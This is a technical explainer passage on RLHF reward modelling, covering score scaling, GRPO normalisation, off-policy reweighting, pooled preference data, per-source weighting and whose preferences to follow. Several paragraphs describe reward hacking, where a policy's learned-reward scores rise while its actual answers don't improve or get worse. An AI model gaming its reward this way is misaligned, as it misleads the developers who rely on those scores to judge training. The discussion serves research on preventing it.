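The solution depends only on the ratio of the score to β. Halving every score therefore has the same effect as doubling the penalty, which also follows directly from the objective:

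E[r / 2] − β KL = ½ (E[r] − 2β KL)

The factor of ½ in front doesn't change where the maximum is. Suppose the reference policy writes each of the four wine answers from the first section a quarter of the time. The table shows how often the best possible policy would write each answer with the original scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2, and with the flattened scores, which are five times smaller.

| Answer, best first | Original scores, β = 1 | Flattened scores, β = 1 | Flattened scores, β = 0.2 | Scores that follow length, β = 1 |
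|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 39% | 84% | 11% |
| B | 11% | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| C | 4% | 21% | 4% | 84% |
| D | 1% | 14% | 1% | 4% |

Flattening makes the policy more cautious, and reducing β to a fifth of its value undoes this completely. If the reward model flattens rewards equally across all prompts, the developer can fix the problem by adjusting β, which needs tuning anyway.

Reducing β does not help when the reward model has lost the correct order of the answers. In the last column, the scores follow length, so the policy learns to write the longest answer, C. Reducing β to 0.2 would raise C's share from 84% to almost 100%.

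Pooling is also unlikely to shrink the score gaps equally for every prompt, because sources disagree more about some subjects than others. If conflicting labels shrank the gaps fivefold for stain removal but not at all for recipes, a β of 0.2 would suit stain removal but be far too weak for recipes. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a weak penalty can let the policy move further from the reference and make its answers less varied, and training can become unstable or exploit errors in the scores.

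### Dividing by the spread within a group

Some learning algorithms remove the scale of the scores automatically. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and converts their scores into

a = (r − m) / s

where m is the mean score of the group and s is its standard deviation. The original wine scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.80. The flattened ones have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.36. Both sets become 1.39, 0.28, −0.28 and −1.39. Since GRPO does this separately for every prompt, it also handles flattening that affects some prompts more than others, which a single β can't do.

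But normalisation also amplifies meaningless differences. Suppose four answers to another prompt are equally good, and small errors give them scores of 0.03, 0.01, 0 and −0.02. These also become 1.39, 0.28, −0.28 and −1.39, so the policy learns as much from this prompt as from the wine question. The distance penalty also offers less protection here, because GRPO keeps it separate from the normalised scores. Dividing the scores by s is therefore roughly like multiplying β by s, which weakens the penalty most when the scores differ least.

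Normalisation can't improve the ratio of real differences to errors either. Suppose each wine score contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2. Errors make up about 1% of the total variance in the original scores and about 24% in the flattened scores. Dividing the flattened scores by s doesn't change that 24%. Whether flattening worsens the ratio depends on its cause. Multiplying finished scores by 0.2 shrinks the errors as well, so the ratio stays the same. Contradictory labels shrink the gaps that the reward model learns, but they don't necessarily shrink its errors.

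A newer benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), tests directly for meaningless differences in score between equally correct answers. It includes questions with many such answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if every correct answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between correct and wrong answers is wider than the gaps among the correct ones. A reward model that fails could teach a policy to favour one correct answer over the others, for example by always answering "green".

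### Why low variance slows training

The exact solution describes the best possible policy, but training usually stops long before reaching it. Razin and colleagues studied how quickly a policy improves during training.

They consider policy gradient methods. In the simplest form, the policy writes answers, and the algorithm makes each one more or less likely in proportion to how far its score is above or below the policy's average for that prompt. If the scores are 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 and 1.9, the differences from the average are 0.1, 0, 0 and −0.1, so the policy hardly changes.

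Their main theorem gives a minimum training time. Let V be the variance of the scores that the starting policy's answers receive, averaged over the training prompts. The time until the average reward for a prompt has risen by a chosen amount is at least

T ≥ c · V^(−1/3)

This holds for both the reward model's score and the true reward. The constant c depends on the size of the improvement, the strength of the distance penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. If all gaps shrink to a fifth of their size, V falls by a factor of 25 and the minimum time rises by a factor of about 2.9.

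One step of the proof was already known. In language models, which use the softmax function to turn internal scores into word probabilities, the gradient vanishes as the variance falls. This alone wouldn't rule out a slow start followed by rapid progress. The new step shows that the higher derivatives vanish too, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

The theorem assumes bounded scores, infinitely small training steps and exact gradients, which would require averaging over every possible answer. Real training estimates the gradient from a few answers and often rescales the scores or the steps. The result is also only a lower bound, so under these assumptions low variance guarantees slow progress, but high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress.

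Two further theorems use a simpler kind of policy that has a separate parameter for every answer. The first proves that a policy can improve arbitrarily slowly when trained with a perfectly accurate reward model, and quickly when trained with one that gets almost every pair wrong. The inaccurate model in the proof gives one excellent answer a very high score and ranks nearly all the others incorrectly. The second theorem proves that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. A reward model that separates only one excellent answer from the rest helps policies that sometimes produce that answer and is useless for policies that practically never do.

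In the experiment, the policy had 2.8 billion parameters and trained for six passes over its prompts. It improved more slowly with the perfectly accurate but flat reward model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes, a learned reward model worked better than the true reward.

After one pass, the variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in true reward. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including the deliberately flat one, so the negative correlations may not hold in general. A combined measure of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

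Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off earlier and sometimes fell. The models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's answers trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy's score rises but its answers don't improve. In a separate test with four public reward models, the one with the widest spread of scores produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise as much.

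Picking the best of several finished answers doesn't have this problem, because a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best one, however close their scores are.

### Reweighting old pairs for a new policy

If the policy has moved away from the answers in the data, developers can collect new labels or try to make better use of the old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) takes the second approach. A reward model of limited capacity can't fit every answer perfectly, so the model that best fits the old policy's answers generally isn't the one that best fits the new policy's, even with unlimited labels.

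Their method has six steps:

1. The starting policy writes two answers to each prompt, and labellers choose between them.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these pairs in the usual way.
3. They train the policy against it until the policy has written 100,000 answers.
4. They calculate how much more likely the current policy is than the starting policy to write each old pair of answers.
5. They train the reward model again on the old pairs, multiplying each pair's loss by this ratio.
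6. They continue training the policy with the new reward model, now penalising distance from the current policy instead of the starting one, and then return to step 4.

The ratio in step 4 is called an importance weight:

w = [π_now(y⁺ | x) · π_now(y⁻ | x)] / [π_start(y⁺ | x) · π_start(y⁻ | x)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the original generator to write the chosen answer and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of six. With enough pairs, the weighted loss on the old answers approaches the loss on new answers from the current policy, without any new answers or labels.

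In practice the weights vary enormously. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time. If both answers have 100 tokens and the current policy finds each token 10% more likely, the weight is 1.1^200, or about 190 million. A few such pairs would outweigh all the others. The researchers' bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. One part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so if the largest weight is ten times higher, it takes a hundred times as many pairs to keep that part the same.

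To control this, they first replaced each weight w with w / (0.9 + 0.1w), which can't exceed 10, and then raised the result to the power of 0.001. A weight of 190 million becomes 1.002, and a weight of one billionth becomes 0.98. In their language model experiments, they therefore retrained the reward model on almost equally weighted pairs.

The results were still good. A Skywork reward model supplied the labels and later judged how often each policy's answers beat reference answers.

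| Policy | Task | Standard RLHF | With two retrained reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | Summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | Summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | Short chats | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Short chats | 66.1% | 69.5% |

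Only the first row averages several runs. When GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the labels and the final judgments instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

The weights probably don't explain most of this improvement. In a single run with the smallest model, standard RLHF reached 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the distance penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one retrained reward model and 71.7% with two. Most of the first round's gain therefore came from letting the policy move further in stages. Weakening the penalty didn't work as well. Ackermann and colleagues also tried resetting parts of training without changing the reward model, which barely helped. These comparisons don't include a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would show what the weights add.

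The clearest evidence for the weights comes from a toy problem in which the researchers used the full weights. Each "answer" was a pair of numbers, and the reward model was a tiny network. The reward model's accuracy fell as the policy moved, and retraining restored it near the policy's new position. After three rounds, the policy was close to the best possible, while standard RLHF had stalled.

Using the method on a pooled dataset would be harder because it needs the probability that the original generator gave to each answer. The company could calculate these probabilities for its own two models if it still had them and knew which answers each one wrote, but not for the competitor's model unless the competitor disclosed them. Weights also can't supply comparisons that the pool lacks. If no generator wrote 600-word answers full of warnings, the reward model still has to extrapolate from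 other answers to predict how people would judge them.

### Benchmark scores and model lineage

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, and the answers in these benchmarks usually come from many different models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies after RLHF.

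Malik and colleagues repeated the comparison with their newer benchmark. They first tested 113 reward models on picking the best of 16 answers by one policy, the same Tülu 3 model that Geng and colleagues started from. The reward models' average results across seven tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge correlated with their benchmark scores at 0.87. So a benchmark built from other models' answers predicted well how reward models would rank this policy's answers, as long as the policy didn't change.

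They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO, a common policy gradient method. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and DPO on the data used for some of the reward models raised this to 60.3. PPO with very weak reward models gave worse results, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored near the DPO result.

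That was true only for reward models that started from the same model as the policy. Results dropped sharply when the starting models differed, for example when the reward model was built on Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3.1 instead of Tülu 3. Both descend from the same base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the drop. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy, and changing the strength of the distance penalty didn't help. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a good reward model's training recipe to one's own model, rather than using the finished reward model.

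They don't explain why lineage matters so much. A reward model that starts from the policy may represent the policy's typical answers in more detail, and so distinguish between them better. Measuring the variance of each reward model's scores for the policy's answers would test this.

A mismatch in prompts also hurt performance. A reward model trained only on the Skywork collection did poorly when the policy trained on prompts from the Tülu 3 collection. Pooling the two collections is one way to avoid this, and it also gave higher average benchmark scores than either collection alone, for every starting model. The Skywork data helped most with safety and staying on topic, and the Tülu 3 data with factual accuracy.

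### When the learned scores rise and quality doesn't

A mismatch can develop even if all the training pairs come from the policy itself. Sun and colleagues had a Llama 3 policy write several answers to each of 120,000 prompts, then scored the answers with a 340-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. For each prompt, they used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and a random other answer as the rejected one.

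Their method, reward-aware preference optimisation, trains a policy to match the size as well as the direction of the gaps between a reward model's scores. DPO and several other methods are special cases of it. They tested it with the judge's own scores and with those of a reward model trained on the pairs. In both cases the policy wrote new answers throughout training. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained policy to the starting one, so 50% means no improvement.

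| Training method | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the fixed pairs | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| New answers, scored by the judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| New answers, scored by the learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |

The learned reward model barely improved the larger policy. During training, its scores kept rising while the judge's fell, so anyone who watched only the reward model's scores would have thought training was going well.

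DPO achieved much more with the same pairs, so they contained useful information. The failure must come from how the reward model learned from them or from how the policy exploited the reward model's errors. The researchers didn't look for the best way to train a reward model, so a better one might have done much more. The result shows that on-policy data at the start of training isn't enough to prevent this failure, but it doesn't show that pooling causes it, since nothing was pooled here.

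Refreshing the data helped, at least with the judge available. Sun and colleagues started each new round from the policy trained in the last one and, for the methods that use fixed pairs, had that policy write new answers for the judge to label. Results improved with every round for both kinds of training. On a separate set of prompts, the 70-billion-parameter policy's win rate rose from 85.5% after one round to 93.8% after three.

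### Mixing old and new answers

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, give evidence against discarding the old pool, even if answers from the current policy are valuable. They used DPO to train each of two 8-billion-parameter policies separately on three equal-sized sets of pairs: one from an existing dataset, one from the policy as it was before training, and one with half from each. A reward model chose the winners among the policy's own answers. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval.

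| Starting policy | Dataset | Before training | Dataset pairs only | Policy's own pairs only | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | UltraFeedback | 8.5% | 14.2% | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Tülu 3 | HelpSteer2 | 8.5% | 14.7% | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | UltraFeedback | 24.4% | 27.9% | 27.3% | 29.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | HelpSteer2 | 24.4% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 29.1% |

The mixture outscored the unmixed datasets every time. The paper reports an average gain of 6.03 points, but that figure matches only the Tülu 3 rows. For Llama 3.1, the average gain is about 3.0 points. The mixture also had the highest average on eight other tests, usually by about one point.

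The two kinds of data seem to help with different tasks. For Llama 3.1, training on the policy's own answers was better by 5.7 points on mathematics and 7.0 on coding, while training on the dataset's answers was better by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Li and Khashabi suggest that a policy's own answers are most useful when there is a right answer, and that outside answers help when people's tastes differ. Each category covers only part of AlpacaEval, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

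These DPO results are about policies, so they don't show that a reward model trained on the mixture would be better. For reward models, the evidence for mixing comes from two experiments. Razin and colleagues found a small loss of accuracy when half of the pairs came from the policy, and Malik and colleagues got higher benchmark scores by combining two collections. Neither experiment compared a policy trained on a mixture with one trained on the same number of fresh pairs labelled by people.

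Collecting new labels takes time and money, but developers no longer consider it unusual. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes workflows that retrain the reward model repeatedly and methods that choose the most informative comparisons for labelling. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to look between rounds for answers with unusually high scores but little independent support, and to test the policy with something other than the reward model that trained it.

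The household-advice company could check for a mismatch by having its staff compare only 200 pairs of answers from the current policy. The reward model's accuracy on those pairs would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a drop from 76% to 59%, like the one in the first table. The score gaps on the same pairs would show whether the reward model separates the policy's answers at all.

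Fresh pairs, however, cover only what the current policy produces. If it never suggests testing a cleaning method on a hidden corner, the reward model can't learn from these pairs that people value this advice, though it might learn that from the competitor's old answers.

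## Weighting examples and modelling their source

The household-advice company has reasons to keep its old pairs after collecting new ones, but it doesn't have to count every pair equally or treat all the labels as if one person had given them. Some methods give less weight in training to pairs considered less useful. This makes sense when the labeller was careless or when style alone is enough to predict which response was preferred, but less so when the labeller wanted something different from the others. Other methods therefore have the reward model represent differences between sources, such as how consistently people chose or what they were looking for.

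### Learning weights from a small target set

It is hard to decide by hand which pairs deserve less weight. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, October 2026) proposes learning the weights from their effect on the finished reward model. The researchers work at Hiddenweights, Arena, UCLA, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Arena runs the website that supplied most of their training data, so it has an interest in showing that its votes are useful.

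Their training loss is the usual one with a weight wᵢ for each pair:

L = −Σ wᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻))

Every weight starts at 1. The researchers set aside a few thousand pairs with trusted labels, drawn from the use they care about, as a target set. They train the reward model on the weighted pairs, measure its loss on the target set, and calculate how that loss would have changed if each training pair had counted slightly more. This derivative is called a metagradient because it is taken through the training process. They then lower a pair's weight, though never below zero, if counting it more would raise the target loss, and raise the weight if counting it more would reduce the loss.

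A single training step shows the logic. If gᵢ is the gradient of pair i's loss, g′ is the gradient of the target loss after the step, and η is the step size, then

∂L_target / ∂wᵢ = −η gᵢ · g′

A pair gets more weight when it changes the reward model in the same direction as the target pairs do. Methods that calculate only one training step ahead take little compute but did worse in these experiments. Driss and colleagues usually split each training run into ten segments, differentiated through a whole segment at a time, and repeated the run up to ten times.

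In the earlier example, answers with bulleted lists win 78 of every 100 rows. If lists win only half the time in the target set, weighting each row that a list wins by 22/78, or about 0.28, balances the wins and losses. The score gap for lists then falls from 1.27 to zero.

One weight per pair can't help with pairs that arrive later. The researchers therefore also tried a formula that predicts the weight from the text:

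w = log(1 + exp(a · φ + b))

Here φ is a list of 4,608 numbers that represents the prompt and both answers, and training the weights means learning a and b. The formula did about as well as separate weights. The researchers then applied the learned formula to a dataset with about 3.5 times as many human-labelled pairs, where it still improved the reward model.

The main reward model had only 0.5 billion parameters. In the central test, it trained on 155,577 pairs labelled by Arena users. The target set consisted of science, mathematics and coding pairs labelled by qualified people or by checks of mathematical correctness. The model's loss on held-out pairs of the same kind was 0.578. The best rival method, which scores the training pairs by their estimated usefulness and discards the worst, reached 0.619. Training with equal weights was only slightly better than guessing, which would give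 0.693. Elsewhere the paper reports 0.663 with equal weights and 0.557 with learned weights for the same two datasets, so the figures evidently depend on the settings.

A loss of 0.578 means the reward model typically assigned the correct label a probability of about 56%, compared with 54% at 0.619. Loss also depends on how far apart the two responses' scores are, so part of the improvement could come from better-scaled scores rather than more correctly ranked pairs.

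Three other tests varied the source of the labels. They used a target set of 3,000 Arena pairs with sophisticated prompts and another 547 such pairs for testing.

- **Bots.** The researchers added 10,000 pairs that Arena had flagged as bot or adversarial activity to between 10,000 and 100,000 human ones. With equal weights, the bot pairs raised the loss, especially when there were few human pairs. Learned weights restored performance in almost every case. The weights of bot pairs drifted down during training, although the method had no information about which pairs those were.
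- **Synthetic labels alone.** Google's Gemini 3 Flash relabelled 110,000 pairs. Its labels matched those of the original users 68% of the time. With equal weights, training on these pairs was much worse than training on 45,000 human-labelled ones. With learned weights, most of that difference disappeared.
- **Human and synthetic labels together.** With equal weights, the mixture was better than synthetic labels alone but no better than the 45,000 human ones. With learned weights, it was better than either source.

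The last result is direct evidence that a pool can contain more useful signal than its best source, yet do no better than that source when every pair is weighted equally. But the test set is small, and with this target the weights sometimes overfitted. On the largest human dataset, the first few updates helped, but later ones kept lowering the loss on the target set while raising it on the test pairs.

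The company could also train directly on its trusted pairs. Driss and colleagues compared this with using the pairs as a target set for learning weights, testing several budgets of science and coding pairs. At every budget, test loss was lowest when they used 250 pairs as the target set and added the rest to the training data. Weights learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model also helped models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so developers don't need to repeat this compute-intensive step at full size.

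In another experiment, the target was a ranking of language models by human votes instead of a set of labels. The researchers chose weights so that the models' average answer scores would follow that ranking. Across nine sets of held-out language models, the median rank correlation was 0.95, up from 0.83 with equal weights. This target is useful for ranking models, but it could be a poor one for RLHF, because a reward model can do well on it just by recognising which model wrote each answer. None of the experiments trained a policy.

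### Lowering the weight of pairs that depend on style

A company without a trusted target set can look for pairs in which the reward model relies on style. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) does this by editing the chosen answer. Simple rules remove headings and bullets, cut repetition and filler, or replace flattering and overconfident phrases. The rules for mathematics and code are stricter and must keep every number. The method uses the edited answers only to measure how much the score gap depends on presentation and does not train on them.

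If m is the original gap and mₖ is the gap after edit k, the sensitivity of a pair is

s = average of |m − mₖ| + μ × (share of edits that reverse the preference)

where μ sets the penalty for reversals. The pair's weight is 1 − s, with a minimum of 0.1. Suppose the chosen answer about the wine stain leads by 1.5 points. If removing its bullets cuts the lead to 1.1, the pair gets a weight of 0.6. If the lead falls to 0.3, the weight is 0.1.

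The rules have little to remove from rows in which a plain answer wins, so these rows keep their full weight and gain influence. In the 78-to-22 example, a list weight of w would make the gap for lists log(78w / 22). If the edits remove the lists completely, w is 1 minus that gap, and the two settle at a gap of 0.52 and a weight of 0.48. The method weakens the shortcut by more than half but doesn't eliminate it, because shrinking the gap also raises the weight of the pairs that favor lists.

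The researchers trained two reward models on HelpSteer3, a single human-labelled dataset, and not on a pool.

| Test | 4 billion parameters, equal weights | With DynaCF | 8 billion parameters, equal weights | With DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0% | 73.1% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 41.3% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 63.5% | 66.1% | 67.9% | 68.0% |

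The largest gain was on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer, but the smaller model's accuracy there only rose from below chance to chance. The larger model's score on RewardBench 2 hardly changed.

Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers updated the weights more often. When they calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy on RM-Bench fell to 66.4%, below the result with equal weights. The untrained model hadn't learned any shortcuts, so its sensitivities were misleading. A developer therefore can't calculate these weights once and publish them with a dataset, whereas the weights of Driss and colleagues carried over to larger models.

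On a pooled dataset, DynaCF might also penalise the wrong source. It measures how many raw points the gap changes by, so pairs from a source with wide gaps will tend to lose more weight than pairs from a source with narrow gaps, even if style accounts for the same share of both. Some readers also prefer a list to a paragraph, and the rules can't distinguish a labeller who found the formatting helpful from one who was fooled by it.

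### Giving each source its own scale

Suppose the company's staff and its contract workers agree about which cleaning advice is best, but the contractors work in a hurry and choose less consistently. Lowering the weight of every contractor label would help a little. It would be better to give each source its own scale, as economists do when they combine surveys with records of real choices:

P(source u prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(γᵤ × (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

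The sources share the same scores, and γᵤ is the scale of source u. This is the logistic form of a model that Jin, Xu and colleagues developed in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) to rank items from many people's comparisons. Their algorithm alternates between improving the scores and the estimate of each person's accuracy. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) includes it among its methods for combining human judgments, and explains that people with a very small γ contribute nearly random comparisons, which count for little.

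Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, and the scale is 1 for the staff and 0.4 for the contractors. Both groups supply the same number of labels for each of the three pairs. Only the contractors have judged a fourth answer, D, which is also worth 2 points.

| Pair | Staff choose the first answer | Contractors choose the first answer | Learned gap, one scale | Learned gap, a scale for each source |
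|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 73% | 60% | 0.66 | 1 |
| B and C | 73% | 60% | 0.66 | 1 |
| A and C | 88% | 69% | 1.33 | 2 |
| D and C | – | 69% | 0.80 | 2 |

With one scale, the reward model ranks A, B and C correctly but scores D half a point below A, only because hurried people judged it. With two scales, A and D get the same score. The first three rows support using a second scale, because the contractors' log-odds there are always 0.4 times the staff's. The model also learns that, for estimating a gap near 1, one staff label carries about as much information as five contractor labels.

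Modelling the source of labels requires a record of who gave each one, and some answers that more than one group judged. Jin and colleagues had this overlap because they ranked a fixed list of items, but in most preference datasets it would have to come from similar answers to similar prompts.

The model fails when the groups want different things. Suppose both groups value advice to test a hidden corner of the rug at 1 point, but the contractors value extra length at 1 point and the staff at −1. If the contractors' scale is fixed at 1, a scale of 1 for the staff fits the labels about the advice perfectly, but the opposing preferences about length cancel, leaving a reward difference of zero. A scale of 0 ignores the staff and reproduces the contractors' preferences exactly. A scale of −1 would match the staff's preference about length but reverse their preference about the advice.

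The first two options have exactly the same average loss, 0.638. So the labels can't settle whether the staff's taste in length should count.

### A distribution of strengths without source labels

Many public datasets no longer record who labelled what. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, borrow a method from economics for this case. Standard DPO multiplies every gap by one fixed number, β, which plays the same role as γ. MixDPO treats β as a random quantity and learns its distribution from the whole dataset, along with the policy. Its loss for a pair with gap Δ is

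L = −log(average of σ(βΔ) over the distribution of β)

In the example above, half the labels have a scale of 1 and half a scale of 0.4. A model given this distribution, but not the source of each label, would predict the pooled win rates for A, B and C exactly and recover gaps of 1, 1 and 2. It would still put D at 1.18 instead of 2, because it would have no information that only the hurried group had judged D. Learning the distribution is also hard. Here the pooled win rates differ from the best single-scale fit by only about half a percentage point, which would take tens of thousands of labels to detect.

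The researchers trained two small policies on three datasets, using two mathematical forms for the distribution. GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's answers with its answers from before preference training.

| Dataset | Policy | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
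| Community Alignment | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Pythia, 2.8 billion | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

Three of the gains are statistically significant, all with Pythia. The gamma version's two large losses on HH-RLHF are also statistically significant. DPO was tested only with β = 0.1, so part of MixDPO's advantage may come from finding a better average strength.

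The learned distribution generally had the highest variance on Community Alignment and tended to have the lowest on HH-RLHF, with PRISM also well above HH-RLHF. Imai and colleagues interpret this variance as a measure of how much preferences differ, which fits how the datasets were built. The preferences in Community Alignment and PRISM came from people sought out for their different values, while those in HH-RLHF came from a smaller group.

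A narrow distribution of β on HH-RLHF isn't evidence that the labellers agreed. β is always positive and changes only how strongly people prefer the better answer, so MixDPO can't directly represent the conflict between the dataset's helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The researchers acknowledge that they model differences in strength and not in direction. The curves they highlight also come from the gamma version, which trained badly on HH-RLHF.

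### Telling the reward model where a label came from

A reward model can represent opposite preferences if its input includes the source. The developers of InternLM2, a Chinese language model from 2024, used an early version of this idea. They trained one reward model on up to 2.4 million pairs from fields such as dialogue, poetry, coding and mathematics. Before each pair they put a system prompt, a short instruction that depended on the kind of preference involved. During RLHF they added the appropriate instruction before scoring each of the policy's answers, but never gave it to the policy. Meta had handled a similar conflict in Llama 2 with separate reward models, whereas the instructions allowed InternLM2's developers to use one.

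InternLM2's developers also changed the loss so that pairs the model already ranked correctly counted for less. At a score gap of 2, such a pair kept only about 6% of its weight, while a pair with the opposite label kept all of it. This focuses training on difficult pairs, but it also magnifies the effect of disagreement. If 88% of people prefer an answer, the usual loss gives a gap of 2 and this one gives about 1.3, so weighting can itself flatten the scores.

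The household-advice company could instruct the model to "judge as the contract workers did" or "judge as the staff did". The model could then learn a gap of 2.94 between answers A and B under one instruction and −1.10 under the other, instead of the pooled gap of 0.41.

Recording the source of each example isn't always enough for a model to learn how the source affects preferences. If the contractors judged only questions about stains and the staff judged only questions about travel, the prompt would already reveal the source. The model could ignore the instruction without increasing its loss, and nobody would know how it would judge a stain question under the staff's instruction. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that HH-RLHF has this structure, because the type of prompt and the labeller's objective are perfectly correlated. The paper tests reward models on six versions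 of the data that vary this correlation, with equal numbers of examples for each objective. The models have to predict what labellers focused on helpfulness would have preferred on the other group's prompts, and some of them receive the objective as an extra input.

Users can also state their preferences themselves. *RMGAP* (2026) is a benchmark for this, with 1,097 sets of four answers in different styles. Each answer has three prompts that call for its style, worded differently but with the same meaning. A reward model that always favoured the same answer in a set would be right for only three of the twelve prompts.

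### Several reward experts

A reward model might learn to distinguish different standards even if nobody recorded the source. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward model four experts, which are parts of the network with their own parameters. A router takes a recording of behaviour as input and sets how much each expert contributes to the score. An extra term in the loss keeps the router from relying on a single expert.

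They tested it on simulated robots rather than text. Annotators compared short recordings of movement, and the researchers trained policies with the rewards learned from those comparisons. On six walking, hopping and running tasks with labels from 100 annotators, the average score rose from 77.4 with one expert to 84.3 with four. On five tasks such as pressing a button or closing a drawer, with labels from ten annotators, the average success rate rose only from 73.4% to 74.6%, and the single expert did better on two of the tasks.

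The researchers also varied the number of annotators but kept the number of pairs constant. With ten annotators, the single-expert and four-expert models did almost equally well. With 100, the single-expert model was much worse, while the four-expert model hardly changed. This supports their view that having several experts helps when annotators apply different standards.

PrefMoE's router receives the behaviour but not the annotator's identity. If one person prefers a fast walk and another a steady one, PrefMoE still gives each recording one score, and the average of their choices determines the gap between the scores. It can learn that speed matters in some situations and stability in others. Four experts also have more parameters than one, which could explain part of the gain. When the researchers flipped another 30% of the labels at random, PrefMoE kept 88% of its original performance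 and the single-expert model kept 74%. Random flips don't reflect differences between people, so something other than modelling those differences must contribute to the gain.

### What each method needs

Like importance weights, these methods can't supply comparisons missing from the pool. They differ in which other problems they leave unsolved and which records they require.

| Method | Needed besides the pairs | Cause of signal loss that it can't repair |
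|---|---|---|
| Weights learned from a target set | Trusted labels from the intended use, but no provenance | Bias or disagreement within the target set |
| DynaCF | Rules for editing style, but no provenance or target set | Contradictory labels, and shortcuts that the rules miss |
| A scale for each source | The source of every label, and answers that several sources judged | Sources that want opposite things |
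| MixDPO | Nothing | Opposite preferences, and differences in noise that depend on the source |
| Source as an input | The source of every label, similar prompts in each source, and a choice of source at use | Disagreement and noise within a source |
| PrefMoE | Nothing | Opposite preferences about the same behaviour |

### Whose preferences to use

Developers can train a reward model that takes the source as an input without deciding which source it should follow, but they have to decide once RLHF begins. A company might, for example, expect 30% of its users to share the contractors' tastes and 70% to share the staff's.

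| Rule | Calculation | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the staff | Gap of −1.10 | B |
| Count how many users would choose each answer | 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 25% = 46% choose A | B |
| Average the score gaps | 0.3 × 2.94 + 0.7 × (−1.10) = 0.11 | A |
| Follow each user's own group | 2.94 or −1.10 | A for 30% of users, B for 70% |

The second and third rules use the same estimates and users but select different answers. Counting users ignores how strongly they feel. Averaging the gaps accounts for this only if both groups are equally consistent in their choices.

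Following the preferences of each user's own group avoids the compromise, but it requires knowing the group and may be the wrong rule for some questions. For example, the company might let users decide the length of their answers but still apply the staff's safety standard to everyone who asks about mixing cleaning products.

Learning weights from a target set also involves deciding whose preferences to favour, though less visibly, through the choice of who labels the target pairs. If the staff label them, training on the contractors' pairs that favour longer answers will raise the target loss, so those pairs will lose weight as if they were mistakes. If the contractors label them, the staff's pairs will lose weight instead.
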